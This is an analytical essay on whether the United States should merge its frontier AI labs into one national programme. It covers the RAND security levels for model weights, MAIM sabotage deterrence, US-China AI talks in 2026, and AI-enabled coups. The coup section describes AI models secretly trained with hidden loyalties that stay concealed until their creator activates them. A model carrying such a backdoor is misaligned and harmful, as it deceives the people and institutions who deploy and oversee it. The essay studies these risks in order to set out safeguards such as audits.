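AI security specialists often use a scale from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attack a system at that level could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
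| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the best intelligence services, on its top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

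The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a lab, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A thief might exploit a software flaw, bribe an engineer or tamper with a server before delivery. The lab has to guard against every method because a thief can succeed with just one.

One defence against model theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. If the only connection out carried 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need nearly four months to copy a one-terabyte model. A company could not run a popular chatbot from such a site, because the chatbot sends out far more text than that every second, but a state programme with no customers could accept the limit.

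Governments also have resources that companies cannot buy. Their intelligence agencies know from their own spying how foreign services attack. Governments can also check job applicants against secret records, get warrants to watch suspects and threaten foreign governments with retaliation. Nevo and colleagues thought labs would need help from intelligence agencies to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. But an agency can give this help to several private labs without owning any of them.

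*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that companies do not publish their security levels. This makes it hard to know how far they fall short. Anthropic gave some indication in May 2025, when it tightened its protections under a standard that covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not state hackers specifically targeting the company. That puts it at roughly SL3, though it may have improved since. The first version of a detailed standard for the top level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, so until then outsiders had little to test a lab against.

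The usual objection to a national project is that it would put everything worth stealing in one place. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, accept that a single project would give attackers fewer ways in (Hadshar and Davidson (2024), *Should there be just one western AGI project?*). Suppose a foreign service has a 10% chance of stealing the weights from any one lab. Its chance of succeeding at least once against five independent labs is:

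1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A single project would be safer than the five existing labs even if its importance led thieves to try hard enough to raise the risk of theft to 30%. However, the government could get much of the benefit by helping those labs. If it cut the risk at each one to 2%, the chance of a theft from at least one would be just under 10%. A theft from the single project would also do more damage, since the thief would get the best of what every lab had learned.

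American agencies have also lost valuable secrets. Spies stole secrets from Los Alamos, and in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the National Security Agency's hacking tools. Attackers used one of those tools in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

A central site would do least to protect the methods behind the models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. The methods are scattered across code, messages, experiments and people's memories, and a spy could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In a merged project, one spy could learn from every former lab at once. General Groves limited this danger in the Manhattan Project by telling most workers very little, but AI researchers who could not compare results would progress more slowly.

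### How a rival might respond

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that a national programme would provoke a rival. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would work only if China accepted either permanent inferiority or the risk that the Americans would lose control of the system. China would have strong reasons to stop the project before either happened. It could also locate the project, because a huge data centre in the desert is visible by satellite.

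The three authors think this vulnerability could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could spy on it, then secretly sabotage its training runs, and finally attack its power stations or data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The authors say they are describing incentives that states already have, not calling for attacks. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to explain in advance what they would respond to, build data centres far from cities and let others check what they are doing.

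The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about how close a training run was to superintelligence, which even the people running it might not know. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, so the rival might not believe the threat.

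Sabotage may not achieve much either. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attack didn't start a war, which supports the case for MAIM, but Iran replaced the machines and had many more a few years later. An AI lab could recover even faster if it kept copies of its weights elsewhere, and a state would have to repeat its attacks to hold the lab back for long.

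History supports the warning about provocation more than the remedy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. If American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing or moved to a secure site, that could alarm the Chinese government in the same way.

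### A two-country example

The table shows how two countries could each start a national programme even though both would prefer that neither did. The numbers are invented. The first in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China keeps its labs separate | China centralises |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps its labs separate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
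| **The United States centralises** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China keeps its labs separate, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 3 by centralising, because a national programme is expensive and disruptive. If China centralises, the United States gets 2 by centralising too and 1 by keeping its labs separate. China faces the same payoffs, so each country prefers to centralise only if the other does.

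Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that China centralises, keeping the labs separate is worth 4 − 3p to the United States and centralising is worth 3 − p, so centralising is better when p exceeds one half. A false report about a secret Chinese programme could be enough to start an American one, and China would then have a real reason to copy it.

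The key assumption is that centralising alone brings only a modest advantage. If centralising alone were worth 3.9 instead of 3, the United States would centralise if it thought the chance of China doing so was more than about 9%. If it were worth 5, perhaps because the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the other, each country would centralise whatever it expected the other to do. Each would then get 2, when both could have had 4 by not centralising. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

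MAIM is an attempt to change that last case, in which one country centralises alone. Suppose that country could expect its rival to attack the programme, and that a successful attack would reduce the programme's value from 5 to zero. Leaving aside the danger of war, a chance of success above 20% would bring the expected value below 4 and remove the reason to centralise first.

If bureaucracy instead made a national programme slower than private labs, a country would not need to race when its rival centralised. Hadshar and Davidson think a faster American project might reduce racing by widening the lead, or might cause China to speed up and cancel the gain. A programme that lost many of its best researchers might not be faster.

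No government was publicly known to have merged its leading labs by early December 2026. But China has responded to American export controls, which are a weaker measure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States would license, because they were trying to build up their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China would therefore be unlikely to ignore an American crash programme.

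### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in late September to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments published the agreement, but the White House text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what they would tell each other.

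In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists described incidents that might lead the two countries to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If one country's AI caused such an attack and the other thought it was deliberate, a quick call could prevent retaliation.

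Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a system that made its own companies report serious incidents. A state that ran its own AI programme would hear about them sooner but might be more reluctant to admit them. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

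The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

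Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He was summarising a private conversation, and no written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, the two governments could disagree about whether the promise covers only the order to attack or also the software that picks targets.

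Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's results might be close to the most the relationship could support, VOA reported. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. Still, regular talks could make the first box of the payoff table easier to maintain. If each side learned enough about the other's plans to doubt that the other had a secret national programme, it would have less reason to start its own.

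### Who might misuse the power

A person who wants to seize power illegally has usually needed many others to help. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways it might happen:

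- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI project secretly trains models to be loyal to her, then supplies them to the armed forces. The loyalty stays hidden until she uses it.
- A few people keep the best AI for planning, weapons and hacking to themselves, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The argument still helps compare state control with corporate control. A president already commands soldiers and police, so AI loyal to him would remove one of the remaining limits on his power. The head of a private lab has no army, so she would have to get her models into government weapons and offices, past buyers with strong reasons to inspect them.

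Elections, courts and a free press limit a president more than they limit a chief executive. Officials must answer questions from Congress, whereas a lab can keep most of its decisions secret. A company that pulled far ahead of its competitors could become very powerful without anyone having voted for it. These concerns support strict public oversight of the labs, but the safety of a government takeover also depends on who controls the government.

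Having several competing labs is a further safeguard, because a model from one company might help find or resist a hidden loyalty in another company's model. Private companies can also refuse government requests, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. This protection is weak, since other labs accepted the Pentagon's terms, but a state-owned lab would offer even less because its staff would work for the government.

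Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power (Forethought). They call their work a rough research note and suggest making AI development safer whether there is one project or several, instead of campaigning for a single project. In the coup report, Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards, some of which a national monopoly would weaken or rule out.

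| Safeguard | With several private labs | With one state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against misuse | Government can enforce them on the labs | Government has to enforce them on itself |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Outside auditors | Auditors with security clearances, ideally answerable to Congress |
| Wide access to the best AI | Agencies, courts and companies can buy it | Other branches of government need guaranteed access |
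| Several independent suppliers for critical systems | Possible | Impossible without foreign models |

Some outside checks on the American labs may begin soon. On 3 December 2026, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said the controls would help ensure that models did not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Its statement did not mention secret loyalties or any limit on what the government may do with AI.

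### Whether one owner would slow down

By September 2026, some AI company leaders wanted to develop AI more slowly. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for outside evaluators in the labs, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

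The only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to let in the evaluators, and Altman promised to match it. A lab loses little by letting in inspectors, but one that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A single owner of all the American labs would have neither problem. It could stop a worrying training run without considering who would benefit, and having fewer separate projects would reduce the chance that a careless one causes a disaster.

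Foreign competitors would limit how long a pause could last. With a lead of about seven months over China, an American programme could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for fourteen, before China caught up. A longer slowdown would need either a larger lead or China's cooperation. Forethought also examines a project run jointly by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it describes most of that work as unfinished. If China took part, such a project could ease the rivalry, but it would leave even fewer independent labs to check it.

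A government can slow the labs down without owning them. Aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. That order stopped people from using the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A law that set the same limit for every lab would solve most of the coordination problem and leave several companies able to check one another's work.

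A single owner would also slow AI development only if it wanted to. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI needed watching, but VOA quotes him opposing anything that would "control or stifle" it. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. A national programme under this administration would probably aim to develop AI faster.

The Manhattan Project continued at the same pace after its original purpose, to get the bomb before Hitler, disappeared. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had strong evidence that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, resigned from Los Alamos for that reason, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.
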